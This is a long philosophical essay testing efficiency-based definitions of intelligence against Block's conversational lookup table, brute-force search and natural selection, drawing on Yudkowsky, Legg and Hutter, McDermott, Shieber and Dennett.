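# Lookup tables, brute-force search and natural selection as tests of efficiency-based definitions of intelligence

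## What does it mean to measure intelligence by efficiency?

An efficiency-based definition of intelligence rates a system by how much it achieves relative to the resources it uses. Achievement covers anything with better and worse outcomes, such as winning a chess game, designing a car or holding a conversation. A resource is anything the system uses up or needs: running time, memory, attempts, energy, data, or the work of building it. Other definitions are based on achievement alone, so two systems that do equally well are equally intelligent, even if one uses far more resources. The disagreement is sharpest over systems that do very well but use enormous resources. Three such systems come up often: an imagined machine that converses by looking up stored replies, a program that tries every possibility, and evolution by natural selection.

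Artificial intelligence researchers have proposed definitions of both kinds. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, collected 71 definitions of intelligence, 18 of them from AI researchers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky singled out a few of the 18 as more than black boxes. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, two pioneers of AI, define it as the power to rapidly find an adequate solution in what appears beforehand to be an immense space of possibilities. The word "rapidly" matters because a slow search of the same space would eventually find the same solution.

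### Optimization power

Dividing achievement by the resources used requires a number for achievement. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one in two blog posts, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts from how rare good outcomes are. A Toyota Corolla contains about 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange them would make a car. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always produce a Corolla without working air conditioning. The car's designers therefore hit a very small target, and one can measure how small it is.

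The calculation needs two inputs. One is a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worse to better by the standard of whatever is doing the optimizing. The other is a measure over outcomes, meaning a rule for how much of the whole space any group of outcomes takes up. When the outcomes are finite in number, counting them will do. Now take the outcome that actually came about, collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. The answer is the chance that a random pick would do as well. These chances get absurdly small (Yudkowsky remarks that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of a book's letters to match a play by Shakespeare), so he turns the fraction upside down and takes the logarithm to base two:

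optimization power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

An outcome that a random pick would match one time in 1,024 is worth 10 bits, and each additional bit halves that probability. Yudkowsky has continued to use this measure. LessWrong's *Optimization* (2026), an encyclopedia page he last edited in May 2026, presents it in the same form, with a one-in-a-million solution worth 19.9 bits.

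A lock with 20 switches, each set to zero or one, has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings, and exactly one of them opens it. Suppose a person cares only about getting the lock open, and every setting counts equally. If the lock ends up open, one setting in 1,048,576 is at least as good as the one achieved, which gives 20 bits. If it ends up shut, every setting is at least as good, so the fraction is one and its logarithm is zero. If any of four settings opened the lock, opening it would give 18 bits.

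This sum doesn't depend on how the lock came open. Someone who reads the setting off a slip of paper gets 20 bits, as does a locksmith who can feel whether a switch is right and corrects them one at a time, or a motor that steps through the settings in order until the bolt moves. Someone who flips the switches blindly, once, and gets lucky also gets 20 bits, which is awkward for the measure. Yudkowsky deals with luck by grading the plan instead of the result. He asks what share of all possible plans would have had an equal or better expected result, which requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how they rank. With a single blind try, every plan is as good as every other, so the lucky flipper's score drops to zero.

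The answer also depends on the measure and the preference ordering. Yudkowsky wants the measure to describe what would happen if nobody were optimizing. If locks left the factory with all switches at zero, and that setting happened to open them, an open lock would be unsurprising and would count for few bits or none. The preference ordering is even easier to abuse. Thirty coin flips produce a one-in-a-billion string, so anyone who supposes that some mind wanted exactly that string can credit the mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky's rule is that one may suppose a preference only if it makes later events easier to predict or shorter to describe by enough to justify the added assumption. He also grants that nobody can compute the figure for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate.

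One of Yudkowsky's readers raised a different worry by comparing a method that climbs the only hill in a landscape with one that finds the highest peak among many. If the two landscapes are the same size, both methods earn the same number of bits, though the landscape with many peaks looks much harder to search. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about how much effort a task takes, and that he was measuring only the size of the target.

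### Dividing by the resources used

Yudkowsky brings in effort when he turns from optimization to intelligence. He recalls a senior AI researcher who suggested measuring an AI system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thinks this treats the resources a system uses as if they were achievements. He compares it to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as "lines produced" when they should count them as "lines spent". He proposes measuring optimization power as before and then dividing it by the resources used. The LessWrong Wiki describes this as an inverse proportion, so a system that uses twice the resources for the same result gets half the score.

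With trials as the resource, the lock gives these figures:

| How the lock comes open | Bits | Trials | Bits per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the setting off a slip of paper | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Feeling for each switch in turn | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Stepping through the settings in order | 20 | about 524,288 on average | about 0.00004 |

The locksmith needs far fewer trials than the motor. The slip of paper needs fewer still, even though reading it takes no skill. But someone had to find the setting and write it down before the slip was any use, and the trials column leaves out that work. This construction work happens once, before anyone uses the system, and is separate from the work the system does for each answer. The same distinction comes up in Yudkowsky's discussion of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, while the machine has to do its work afresh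 in every game.

He may have had something like this in mind when he put an alternative directly beside the proposal to divide. One might instead measure, he writes, how much prior "cognitive optimization" (roughly, design work by a mind) it would take to get the same result with equal or fewer resources. He gives the idea only one sentence, which can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a system is more intelligent the more design work it would take to match its result within the same resources. The motor then scores very low, because anybody can rig up a counter that opens the lock in half a million tries. The slip still scores well, because nobody can match a one-try opening without first learning all 20 switch positions. On the second reading, prior work is added to the resources we divide by. The slip then loses its advantage, because the search that produced it is counted too.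 Only the second reading gives a sensible result for the slip, but it raises an accounting problem: if the slip opens the lock a million times, the work of producing it is spread over a million openings, and very little of it counts against each one.

Tim Tyler, commenting under *Optimization*, gave a short argument for dividing by the resources used. If one leaves out the number of evaluations, the time and the resources, he wrote, "the 'best' algorithm is usually an exhaustive search". A program that tries every candidate and keeps the best one finds the top-ranked outcome, and no method can score more bits than that.

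The lock can't show the effect well because it is only ever open or shut, so suppose that the 1,048,576 settings are delivery routes of different lengths. An experienced dispatcher looks at 50 of them and picks one of the 1,024 shortest, which amounts to 10 bits of optimization power. A program that measures every route finds the shortest, which amounts to 20 bits. The program has more optimization power, but the dispatcher achieves 0.2 bits per route examined and the program only about 0.00002. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* made the same complaint, that the figure didn't account for the number of trials and seemed to depend mostly on the size of the problem. Both comments are objections to using optimization power by itself as a measure of merit. They don't apply to the ratio, which Yudkowsky had already proposed in the September post.

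He also had a reason to keep the undivided figure. He argues that power is what matters when the question is whether an AI could do great harm or great good. If a machine kills people, the harm is the same even if the machine is merely mechanical or wasteful. So the division helps define the word "intelligence", but it doesn't show how dangerous a system is.

Yudkowsky's full formula, "efficient cross-domain optimization", also requires ability across different domains. Keenan (2008), a blogger who took up the definition, quotes an illustration of this requirement. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, whereas a human can watch either of them and learn to do the same. A system that is superb at one task and useless at the rest therefore falls short of the definition, however few resources it uses. People have never agreed on exactly how to count those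 resources. The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky at the time that simply dividing by resources made little sense, and the AI researcher François Chollet later proposed a definition that counts a system's experience and built-in knowledge against it.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known definition of intelligence that doesn't depend on how much memory or computing time an agent uses: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formula is Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed limit. V is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count more.

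Slow learning is the one kind of inefficiency that can lower the score, because an environment can give smaller rewards for later success. A motor that tries the lock's settings by physically throwing the switches may therefore score lower, while a machine that ran through a million settings internally between moves would lose nothing.

### Testing a definition by extreme cases

Achievement and efficiency mostly go together in everyday life. The stronger of two chess players usually also gets more out of each minute of thought, so ordinary examples cannot settle whether "intelligent" describes achievement or efficiency. Settling this requires a case that is very high on one and very low on the other. We can then compare what the definition implies about that case with the judgment people hold firmly after thinking it over. If the two conflict, we can give up the definition, or keep it and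 explain why the judgment was wrong.

A critic who argues this way does not need to offer a better definition. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block, the philosopher who devised the conversation machine, points out that we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips are alive, even without a detailed theory of what life is.

How serious a counterexample is depends on what the definition is for. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) notes that people discussed self-driving cars seriously before anyone had defined the term exactly, though a term must carry some information to be useful. A working definition of this kind can still be useful despite a strange exception, but the same exception is a more serious problem for a claim about what intelligence really is.

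Legg and Hutter use a thought experiment to argue against measuring intelligence by efficiency. Suppose a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human. Nobody, they say, would call the rat more intelligent than a human because its brain is so much smaller. They also argue that if limits on computing are a fact of nature, every real agent already works under them, so the definition need not mention them. If they are not, someone might one day build extremely powerful machines on a new model of computing, and it would be odd to deny that those machines were intelligent. The rat is a good counterexample to a plain ratio of achievement to resources, which would score it above a human for achieving the same with a smaller brain. It does not count against a more modest view, on which a system gets no extra credit for using few resources but is marked down for using excessive amounts. Testing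 that view requires examples of systems that use excessive amounts.

Block's lookup table uses a huge amount of memory but almost no computation to reply, because it stores a response for every turn a typed conversation could take. Exhaustive search needs hardly any memory but many trials. Natural selection takes many lives and a long time. It counts as an optimizer in Yudkowsky's sense, with reproductive success as its implicit ordering, because it keeps helpful chance changes and builds on them, which shaking a box of atoms would never do. He still calls it "stupid by human standards". In 2008 he wrote that human engineers could not yet build a butterfly, but that they used vastly less time and material than a planet of evolving species and were catching up fast.

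Lookup tables, brute-force search and natural selection use different resources, so a definition of intelligence that counts only one resource will exclude one of them but not another. A lookup table scores very well if the definition counts only trials, and brute-force search scores well if it counts only memory.

### Two senses of "intelligent"

Block and Yudkowsky mean different things by "intelligence", and arguments about these cases often switch between the two meanings. Block means "something like the possession of thought or reason", which a thing either has or lacks. He says he is not using the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. In a footnote he considers a person of very low ability with a photographic memory, who memorizes lines written by brilliant philosophers in order to seem clever. This person is not intelligent by the comparative standard, but is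 intelligent in Block's sense, because it takes some thought to want to seem clever and to see that memorizing lines is a way to do it.

Yudkowsky treats intelligence as a matter of degree. When he calls evolution stupid, he is placing it low on a scale that also includes engineers, and that ranking doesn't depend on whether evolution thinks.

A bored person who steps through the lock's settings one by one earns the same 0.00004 bits per trial as the motor, though the person has thought and reason and the motor has none. The ratio also stays above zero for anything that opens the lock, however wasteful. Dividing by resources can therefore rank a system as barely intelligent, but it cannot establish, as Block claims, that his machine has no intelligence at all. Reaching that verdict from an efficiency measure requires something more, perhaps a threshold below which a system does not count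 as intelligent, or an argument that gross waste is a sign that no thinking is going on. Conversely, proving that the lookup table has no thoughts would not change its number of bits per unit of memory.

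## What is Block's lookup table, and why does he say it has no intelligence?

Block designed his machine to refute a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test. In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer for a fixed time, such as an hour. The computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Some people concluded that being intelligent simply means being able to pass.

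Block improves this definition before he attacks it. One problem is that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting words like "father" and returning stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block, who was a referee at a 1991 contest in Boston, reports in his textbook chapter *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that a version of ELIZA convinced five of the ten judges there that it was human. He therefore removes the judge from the definition and assumes, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning minds.

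He also replaces the disposition to reply sensibly with the capacity to do so. A paralyzed person, or a clever one who has decided to act stupid, won't give sensible replies but still has the capacity. The improved definition of intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give a sensible series of replies to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The last clause excludes a system that does well only because nobody asked it anything hard.

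### How the machine works

A person can press only so many keys in an hour, so the number of possible one-hour conversations is finite. Block defines a typable string as any series of sentences that a person could type in an hour. He calls a typable string sensible if it reads as a conversation in which at least one of the two parties makes sense throughout, even if the other types nonsense. Block imagines a large team of clever programmers, with plenty of time and a very large grant, who record every sensible string on tape.

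The judge now types a sentence, A. The machine finds the strings on its tape that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types out its fourth sentence. It repeats this process until the hour is up. It has no grammar or store of facts and only compares strings of characters.

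A second version of the machine needs less tape. The programmers choose one reply to each possible opening sentence, then one to each thing the judge could type next, and so on. This produces a tree that branches only where the judge types. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers imitate one person, Block's aunt, whose nephew has brought her to a teletype room to answer silly questions. She is Aunt Bertha in the 1981 paper and Aunt Bubbles in the later chapter.

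The tree fixes the machine's replies, so the judge's messages are enough to find the next one. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, uses this to shorten the entries. Of the four entries below, the first two come from Block's chapter, and the other two continue his example to a third message.

| Everything the judge has typed so far | Stored reply |
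| --- | --- |
| Explain general relativity | Ask my nephew, he's the professor |
| Explain general relativity; xyxyxyxyxyxyxy! | My nephew warned me that you might type some weird messages |
| Explain general relativity; xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!; What did I ask you first? | Something about relativity |
| What's for dinner?; xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!; What did I ask you first? | You wanted to know about dinner |

In the last two rows, the judge's final message is the same but the replies differ, so the machine seems to remember how the conversation began. It is only at a different place in the list. McDermott's example is a judge who gives his name as Pradeep and warns that he will ask about it later. An ordinary program would save the name and use one script for everybody, whereas Block's machine has a separate subtree for every name a judge could type.

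McDermott also notices that the timing of the replies would expose the machine. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so each stored reply must include the times at which to print its characters, with a pause at the start while she appears to work out the answer.

Block thinks the same design could control a whole body. An intelligent Martian could have eyes like movie cameras, which deliver a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are only finitely many such series of a given length, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a person in every situation by looking up each action in a list. Philosophers usually call the conversational machine Blockhead, a name that Block traces to a 1993 work by Frank Jackson.

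### How large the table is

Block starts from an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them also make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500 strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because only the judge's 50 sentences vary, so the same figures give 10^750 conversations. Neither total includes conversations in which the judge types nonsense.

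McDermott counts the messages the judge could type. A keyboard with 94 visible characters and a space allows about 7.3 × 10^988 messages of the maximum 500 characters, nearly all of them gibberish. He therefore limits the judge to 85 words per message, mostly from a list of 10,000 common ones, with small allowances for invented words and punctuation. This leaves about 3.3 × 10^367 messages, which is the number of branches at every point where the judge speaks. He estimates that the tree for 50 exchanges has about 10^17,500 nodes. His own figures give something nearer 10^18,350, since 367 times 50 is 18,350, but the error doesn't affect his argument. He calculates that the observable universe contains only about 2 × 10^185 cubes whose sides are one Planck length, a unit far smaller than any particle, so the branches at a single node would outnumber them.

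The table would still be enormous if the conversation used simpler language. In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), a blog post about machines of this kind, Yudkowsky calculates that twenty remarks of ten words each would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries in Basic English, a version of English with only 850 words.

### Why the machine need not be buildable

Block agrees that the machine is too big to exist, at least in matter as we know it. He says he needs only logical possibility, meaning that the machine's description contains no contradiction. He is challenging a definition, which has to hold in every case that anyone can coherently describe. In the later chapter, Block compares the definition of intelligence with that of a bachelor. Even a universe with different laws of physics would contain no married bachelors, and if intelligence were just the ability to pass the Turing test, that universe would also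 contain no unintelligent machines that pass.

To make the machine a little less far-fetched, Block suggests that its tapes might fit into a space the size of a human head if matter somewhere could be divided without limit. He would still call that machine unintelligent, so his objection isn't really about size. Someone who calls the machine unintelligent because it uses too much memory has a different reason, and would have to reconsider a version that fits in a head.

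Block also suggests combining a small number of trees with tricks like ELIZA's. McDermott rejects this because "one man's tricks are another man's trade". A program that saves the judge's name, follows the topic and works out what a sentence means is no longer a lookup table, and whether it is intelligent is a separate question. I think McDermott is right about that, but Block's argument doesn't need the hybrid.

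The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts Block's logical point but asks how much it matters in practice. Shieber (2006) argues that the Turing test still works if we treat passing it as statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence and make weak assumptions about which machines could exist. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a test a lookup-table machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and sending information. He reports in a blog post, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that the limit is a few seconds at most. A judge who has talked to a real machine for an hour can therefore be sure that it isn't a Blockhead. This is a good answer to anyone who uses Block's example to argue that a real system might pass just by looking everything up. It doesn't answer Block's objection to the definition,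 because he never claimed that anyone could build the machine.

### From the table to psychologism

Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation even though one is fully intelligent and the other isn't intelligent at all. The difference would have to lie in how they process information. Block calls the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the internal processing that produces it "psychologism".

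Psychologism requires only that at least one kind of processing rule out intelligence, and it accepts that many other kinds are compatible with it. Block imagines that we befriend Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our movies, and that psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude chauvinism to decide that the Martians had never been intelligent. Block admits that he can't say much about what the kinds of processing compatible with intelligence have in common. He says his machine lacks a "richness", which may involve applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving.

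Block isn't sure what he would say if human brains turned out to work by searching strings. He might have to call his machine intelligent, if "intelligent" simply refers to whatever goes on in human heads. But he compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can admit that God would exist in that case and remain an atheist. Block thinks the evidence from psychology is overwhelmingly against brains working that way.

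### Is the intelligence the programmers'?

Block first explains his verdict by saying that all the intelligence the machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He denies that the same is true of every program. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it went on to show would be its own, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own however hard the parents worked. His machine is different because its programmers thought of every reply it gives. If it makes a clever pun, they may remember that Jones came up with that pun for that conversation. McDermott describes the opposite case, a game-playing program that finds a forced win too deep for its programmer to have seen, so the programmer can't take credit for the move.

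Block supports the point with a story about chess, which the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, as black against one and white against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's move against the second and the second's reply against the first, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but he got the method from a comic book, so they are no evidence of how clever he is. Block concludes that a performance is misleading to the degree that it merely echoes another system's intelligence.

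However, this only removes a reason for calling the machine intelligent. Jones and the person who memorizes philosophers' lines are both intelligent in Block's sense all along, so Block needs a further argument to get from "no evidence of intelligence" to "no intelligence".

Block explains in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". A machine with the same tape that came about by cosmic accident, without programmers, would be just as unintelligent, even though it wouldn't be repeating anyone's answers. The philosopher Pruss (2024) also describes a table that needs no author. Suppose there is a fact about what Alice would say at each point in every possible interrogation. Then a machine that contains all those answers is possible, whether or not anybody knows them. So Block's basic reason can't be that the intelligence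 belongs to the programmers, because his verdict is meant to cover tables that have no programmers.

The slip of paper that opens the 20-bit lock works the same way. A splash of ink could dry into the right 20 digits, with a chance of one in 1,048,576 if every string is equally likely. That slip would open the lock on the first try, just as a handwritten one would, and both would do so without computing the digits.

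### Where did the table come from?

Yudkowsky thinks philosophers pass over the table's origin too quickly. His post is about consciousness, so it bears on intelligence only by analogy. The "GLUT" in its title is a giant lookup table that controls a human body, and the question is whether that body would be a zombie, which in philosophy means something that behaves like a person without being conscious. Almost every possible table would produce gibberish, so a table that talks like a person is extremely improbable, and Yudkowsky asks what produced it.

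The obvious way to make such a table is to run a complete computational description of a human brain on every possible series of inputs and store the outputs. The table's sentences about consciousness then come from a conscious process, and *GAZP vs. GLUT* compares the table to a cellphone, which also outputs sentences it didn't compose. A philosopher may answer that the makers wrote down all possible tables and then took out one that happened to match a human brain. Yudkowsky replies that whatever picked out that table was probably conscious, and that if the philosopher insists it was pure luck, then the philosopher did the picking by specifying the lucky case. But at the end of the post he says that a table someone really did draw by chance wouldn't be conscious, because there has to be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs.

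That concession means he agrees with Block about the accidental table, at least about consciousness. His reply counters a different claim, that the table shows how fluent talk could exist with no mind anywhere behind it. Unless the table arose by an extraordinary accident, somebody or something did the thinking earlier, and that thinking is part of the work of building the machine, even if the finished machine does almost no work for each reply.

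Block had already considered a case similar to the cellphone, a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end. The radio also gives sensible replies, but the person thinks them up after hearing the questions, whereas the table's programmers finish their work before the judge types anything. Block therefore says that the table has its own capacity to reply and the radio does not. The table needs that capacity to count against the definition.

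McDermott doesn't think this difference matters that much. If an actor answered the judge live as Aunt Bertha, entering that actor as a computer program would be cheating. If 10^367 actors each recorded a reply to one possible message just before the judge typed, and the judge heard only the recording that fit, the judge would still be talking to actors. The actors could then stay two messages ahead, then three, until they had recorded the whole tree in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the cheating stops, so he disqualifies any table that thinking beings made by acting out the conversations.

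There does seem to be such a point, though. While the actors are only a few messages ahead, they use each new message to decide which branches to drop and which to extend, so the judge still affects what they do. Once they have recorded the whole tree, nothing the judge types reaches them. That is where Block draws his line. McDermott can fairly say that it's odd for so much to depend on the last step. But even if he wins that argument, it shows only that the table is a poor contestant, which is no reason to think it intelligent.

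### Could the table be an intelligent program in another form?

McDermott's main argument goes further and challenges Block's verdict most directly. He asks us to allow that some computer program might accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, with beliefs and desires like hers, though he sets aside what her experiences feel like. Such a program would read a message, work out a reaction using what it knows, update its knowledge, and read the next message. He then shows how to turn this program into Blockhead by steps that never change its behavior.

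The first step adds a test for every message the judge could type, with a separate copy of the reaction code for each. Within each copy, the message and the program's knowledge are fixed, and any random numbers are drawn in advance. The code can then produce only one result, so it is replaced with an instruction to print a certain string at certain times. The same step is repeated within every branch for the judge's second message, then the third, until every branch has used up its hour. The result is a gigantic list of instructions of the form "if the judge has typed this and then this, print that". This list has no separate store of knowledge. The original program recorded in a single place that Bertha's husband is called Herb, but in the list the name appears in every branch where a judge asks for it.

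The lock is a small example of this. The locksmith's method is a loop that runs 20 times, once for each switch. Someone could replace the loop with a table with an entry for every series of "right" and "wrong" that the locksmith might have felt so far. There are two such series after one switch, four after two, and 1,048,576 after all 20, for a total of 2,097,150 entries. A person who followed the table would open the lock in the same 20 steps as the locksmith.

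McDermott asks at which step the intelligent program stops being intelligent. He can't find one, so he concludes that the table has whatever mental states the original program had, and that nobody can dismiss the idea of an intelligent Blockhead without argument. He thinks people dismiss it because they picture a clerk who looks things up. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had compared the machine to someone who can find square roots only in a printed table, and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott replies that they are judging the part that looks things up, when they should be judging the program and the table together.

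He also points out that we can learn very little about a machine from its tree alone. Any computer that runs for an hour passes through a finite number of states, so even a program that reasons brilliantly has a tree of possible conversations. We can know that a machine follows such a tree without knowing how it gets from one node to the next. This is a sound criticism of anyone who infers stupidity from the tree alone, but Block also specifies that his machine moves between nodes by matching strings and printing what comes next.

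The problem with the step-by-step argument is that many harmless-looking changes can add up to a large one. Here, replacing code with a stored string removes the computing. When the judge asks for 40,803 divided by 203, the original program does the division, whereas the table waits for the stored number of milliseconds and prints 201 without doing any division. Each place in the tree still corresponds to a state that the original program could have been in, so it is not obviously nonsense to say that at a certain place the table "believes" the judge is called Pradeep. But the table does none of the reasoning that the program did between question and answer, and by "intelligence" Block meant the possession of thought or reason.

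The reasoning happened earlier, while somebody was making the table. To fill in each reply, the makers have to run the model of Aunt Bertha on that message. McDermott calls the conversion "perfectly mindless", but he assumes that the model has mental states when it runs, and the makers would run it an astronomical number of times. Yudkowsky says the same procedure would create "uncounted googols of human beings" (a googol is 10^100). Running the model this way is hard to reconcile with McDermott's rule against tables that thinking beings made by acting out the conversations.

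The idea that a table inherits mental states from a program also doesn't fit the accidental table, which was never a program. Suppose one table comes from a model of Aunt Bertha and an identical one comes from a cosmic accident. If only the first has beliefs, then its beliefs depend on its history and on nothing inside it. If both do, then the conversion from program to table doesn't explain why they have beliefs, and McDermott needs a separate reason to credit a table with beliefs because it matches some possible mind. So his argument succeeds against people who think it obvious that no lookup table could have mental states of any kind, but it doesn't refute Block's narrower claim that a machine which only matches strings does no reasoning while it answers.

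### Does the fault lie in the behavior?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the machine lacks intelligence but disagrees about why. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that it lacks intelligence because of how it uses language, not because of its internal processes. If so, the example supports a form of behaviorism, because we could tell that the machine is unintelligent without looking inside. Ben-Yami cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be "chaos inside".

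For this to work, something must be wrong with the machine's behavior, and Block discusses two candidates. First, the machine can't discuss this morning's news if the programmers finished the tape last year. Block answers that an intelligent castaway couldn't either, and that the programmers could update the tape. The second candidate is more serious. The definition requires sensible replies to any series of remarks, and a one-hour table contains no replies for the second hour. Block answers that a longer tape would cover a conversation of any given length, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

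The two cases can still seem different, because a person stops from tiredness or death, while the table stops when its list ends. Block accepts that a person with unlimited memory and patience might go on forever, and that his machine could not. But that description of the person separates the mechanisms of thought from those of memory and motivation, and a strict behaviorist can't mention any of them. Ben-Yami's objection is therefore strong against the step from Blockhead to psychologism if we may judge a system by more than a test of fixed length. If the test has a limit and every reply within it is sensible, as Block stipulates, Ben-Yami has no faulty reply to point to. A behaviorist could also amend the definition to exclude machines that run into a combinatorial explosion, but whether a machine does so depends on what happens inside it.

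## Does counting resources rule out the lookup table?

At a 1978 conference in Cincinnati, the philosopher Daniel Dennett responded to an early version of Block's paper by proposing a way to save the definition. Sensible replies would count as intelligence only if the system produced them in a way that "averts exponential explosion of search". Resources explode exponentially when each added step of a task multiplies them by a constant. If one more step takes ten times the memory, three more steps take a thousand times. Dennett's condition echoes the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who saw preventing such growth as the task of intelligence. Block's table fails this condition because each further remark the judge can make multiplies the number of entries.

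Block discusses a condition on resources as the eighth objection to his argument. He replies that adding the condition means giving up behaviorism, that the condition is either too weak or too strong, and that it fixes only one problem. He had a yes-or-no condition in mind, but a ratio like Yudkowsky's gives every system a score, which affects how well his replies work.

### Does the condition give up behaviorism?

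Block concludes that a behaviorist who accepts Dennett's condition has conceded psychologism, because the behaviorist no longer judges a system by its replies alone.

That is a good answer to a behaviorist, but it doesn't count against an efficiency-based definition, because Yudkowsky's ratio always required looking at the resources a system uses. The concession is also smaller than the word "psychologism" suggests. Someone could measure the machine's resources by weighing its tapes or reading its electricity meter, without learning anything about how it matches strings. Block calls the condition minimal. It makes intelligence depend on something besides behavior, but not on the "richness" of processing that he thinks his machine lacks.

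### Postponing an explosion or avoiding it

Block next considers two meanings of "averts". In the weaker sense, a system averts the explosion if its task ends before its exponentially growing needs exceed the supply. His machine, or a variant with some memory-saving tricks, may then count as intelligent, since it might last through a reasonable Turing test. In the stronger sense, a system must avoid exponential growth altogether. People may fail this test, because our minds, like many AI programs, may succeed only by postponing the explosion for long enough.

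Whether people would also fail a test of efficiency depends on which task is getting longer. In conversation, the hundredth remark doesn't take ten times as much thought as the ninety-ninth, so people, unlike the lookup table, seem to avoid an explosion in the resources they need as the conversation gets longer. But Scott Aaronson, a theorist of computational complexity, sees no reason to believe that people can avoid such an explosion when solving every large puzzle of the Sudoku or jigsaw type. A definition that required efficiency at every task would probably exclude everyone. Dennett's condition concerns replies in a conversation, and Block has shown only that people might fail it there.

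A graded measure mostly escapes the dilemma, because it doesn't require a choice between postponing and avoiding. The table version of the locksmith's method needs 62 entries for a lock with five switches, 2,046 for ten and 2,097,150 for twenty. Opening these locks is worth 5, 10 and 20 bits, so the table scores about 0.08, 0.005 and 0.00001 bits per entry. The locksmith's loop uses the same few instructions for any number of switches, so its score per instruction rises with the size of the lock. If the locksmith also had a habit whose resource needs exploded on longer locks, the score would drop, but we wouldn't have to conclude that the locksmith was mindless.

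But Block's verdict that the lookup table has no intelligence at all still requires a cutoff, and the disagreement about how much combinatorial explosion to allow recurs as a disagreement about where to put that cutoff.

### Machines that escape the condition

Block's remaining complaint is that Dennett's condition is ad hoc. If we add a clause to exclude one counterexample, we can't be sure that nobody will find another, and he offers some candidates. One is a computer that simulates you by calculating the path of every elementary particle in your body. It starts with their positions, velocities and charges at one moment (Block assumes Newtonian physics for convenience). It then works out how they move when light from the screen reaches your eyes, and so which keys your fingers press. It uses the same equations throughout, so a longer conversation needs more running time but doesn't cause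 a combinatorial explosion. Block thinks the machine would behave as you do when you are doing philosophy, while only computing trajectories.

He adds a machine that simulates your neurons and another that applies a complete theory of your psychology. To make the psychological simulator seem less like a thinker, he replaces its computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your mental mechanisms. When someone asks the robot who its favorite philosopher is, the person looks at a description of the sounds, deduces that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it, all without understanding the question or the answer.

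These cases are much weaker than the table. Block says only that the machines are "arguably" unintelligent and that he lacks the space to argue it fully. In a footnote he warns that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that a molecule-sized person standing inside a human brain would see nothing that looked like experience either. In the same footnote, Block justifies calling the little person's robot unintelligent on the grounds that the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. The particle simulator does rather well by that standard, since the states that represent one neuron firing help to bring about the states that represent the next one firing. Shieber (2007) reports in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that Block told him in 2002 that the claim about the psychological simulator went too far.

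The particle simulator is also inefficient. A human body has roughly 10^28 atoms and a brain roughly 10^14 synapses, so simulating every atom means tracking at least 10^14 times as many things as simulating every synapse. The particle simulator passes a test that rules out only explosive growth, but a graded measure would place it far below the person it imitates. The psychological simulator is a harder case because it might be no larger than the mind it describes, and then counting resources would not exclude it even if it doesn't think.

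Shieber argues that the condition is not ad hoc, because it states precisely what people already object to in the table, which is that it has memorized its answers. Others have had independent reasons to count resources. Slow search, rather than anything Block wrote, led Lenat and Feigenbaum to put "rapidly" into their definition and Tim Tyler to want to divide by resources.

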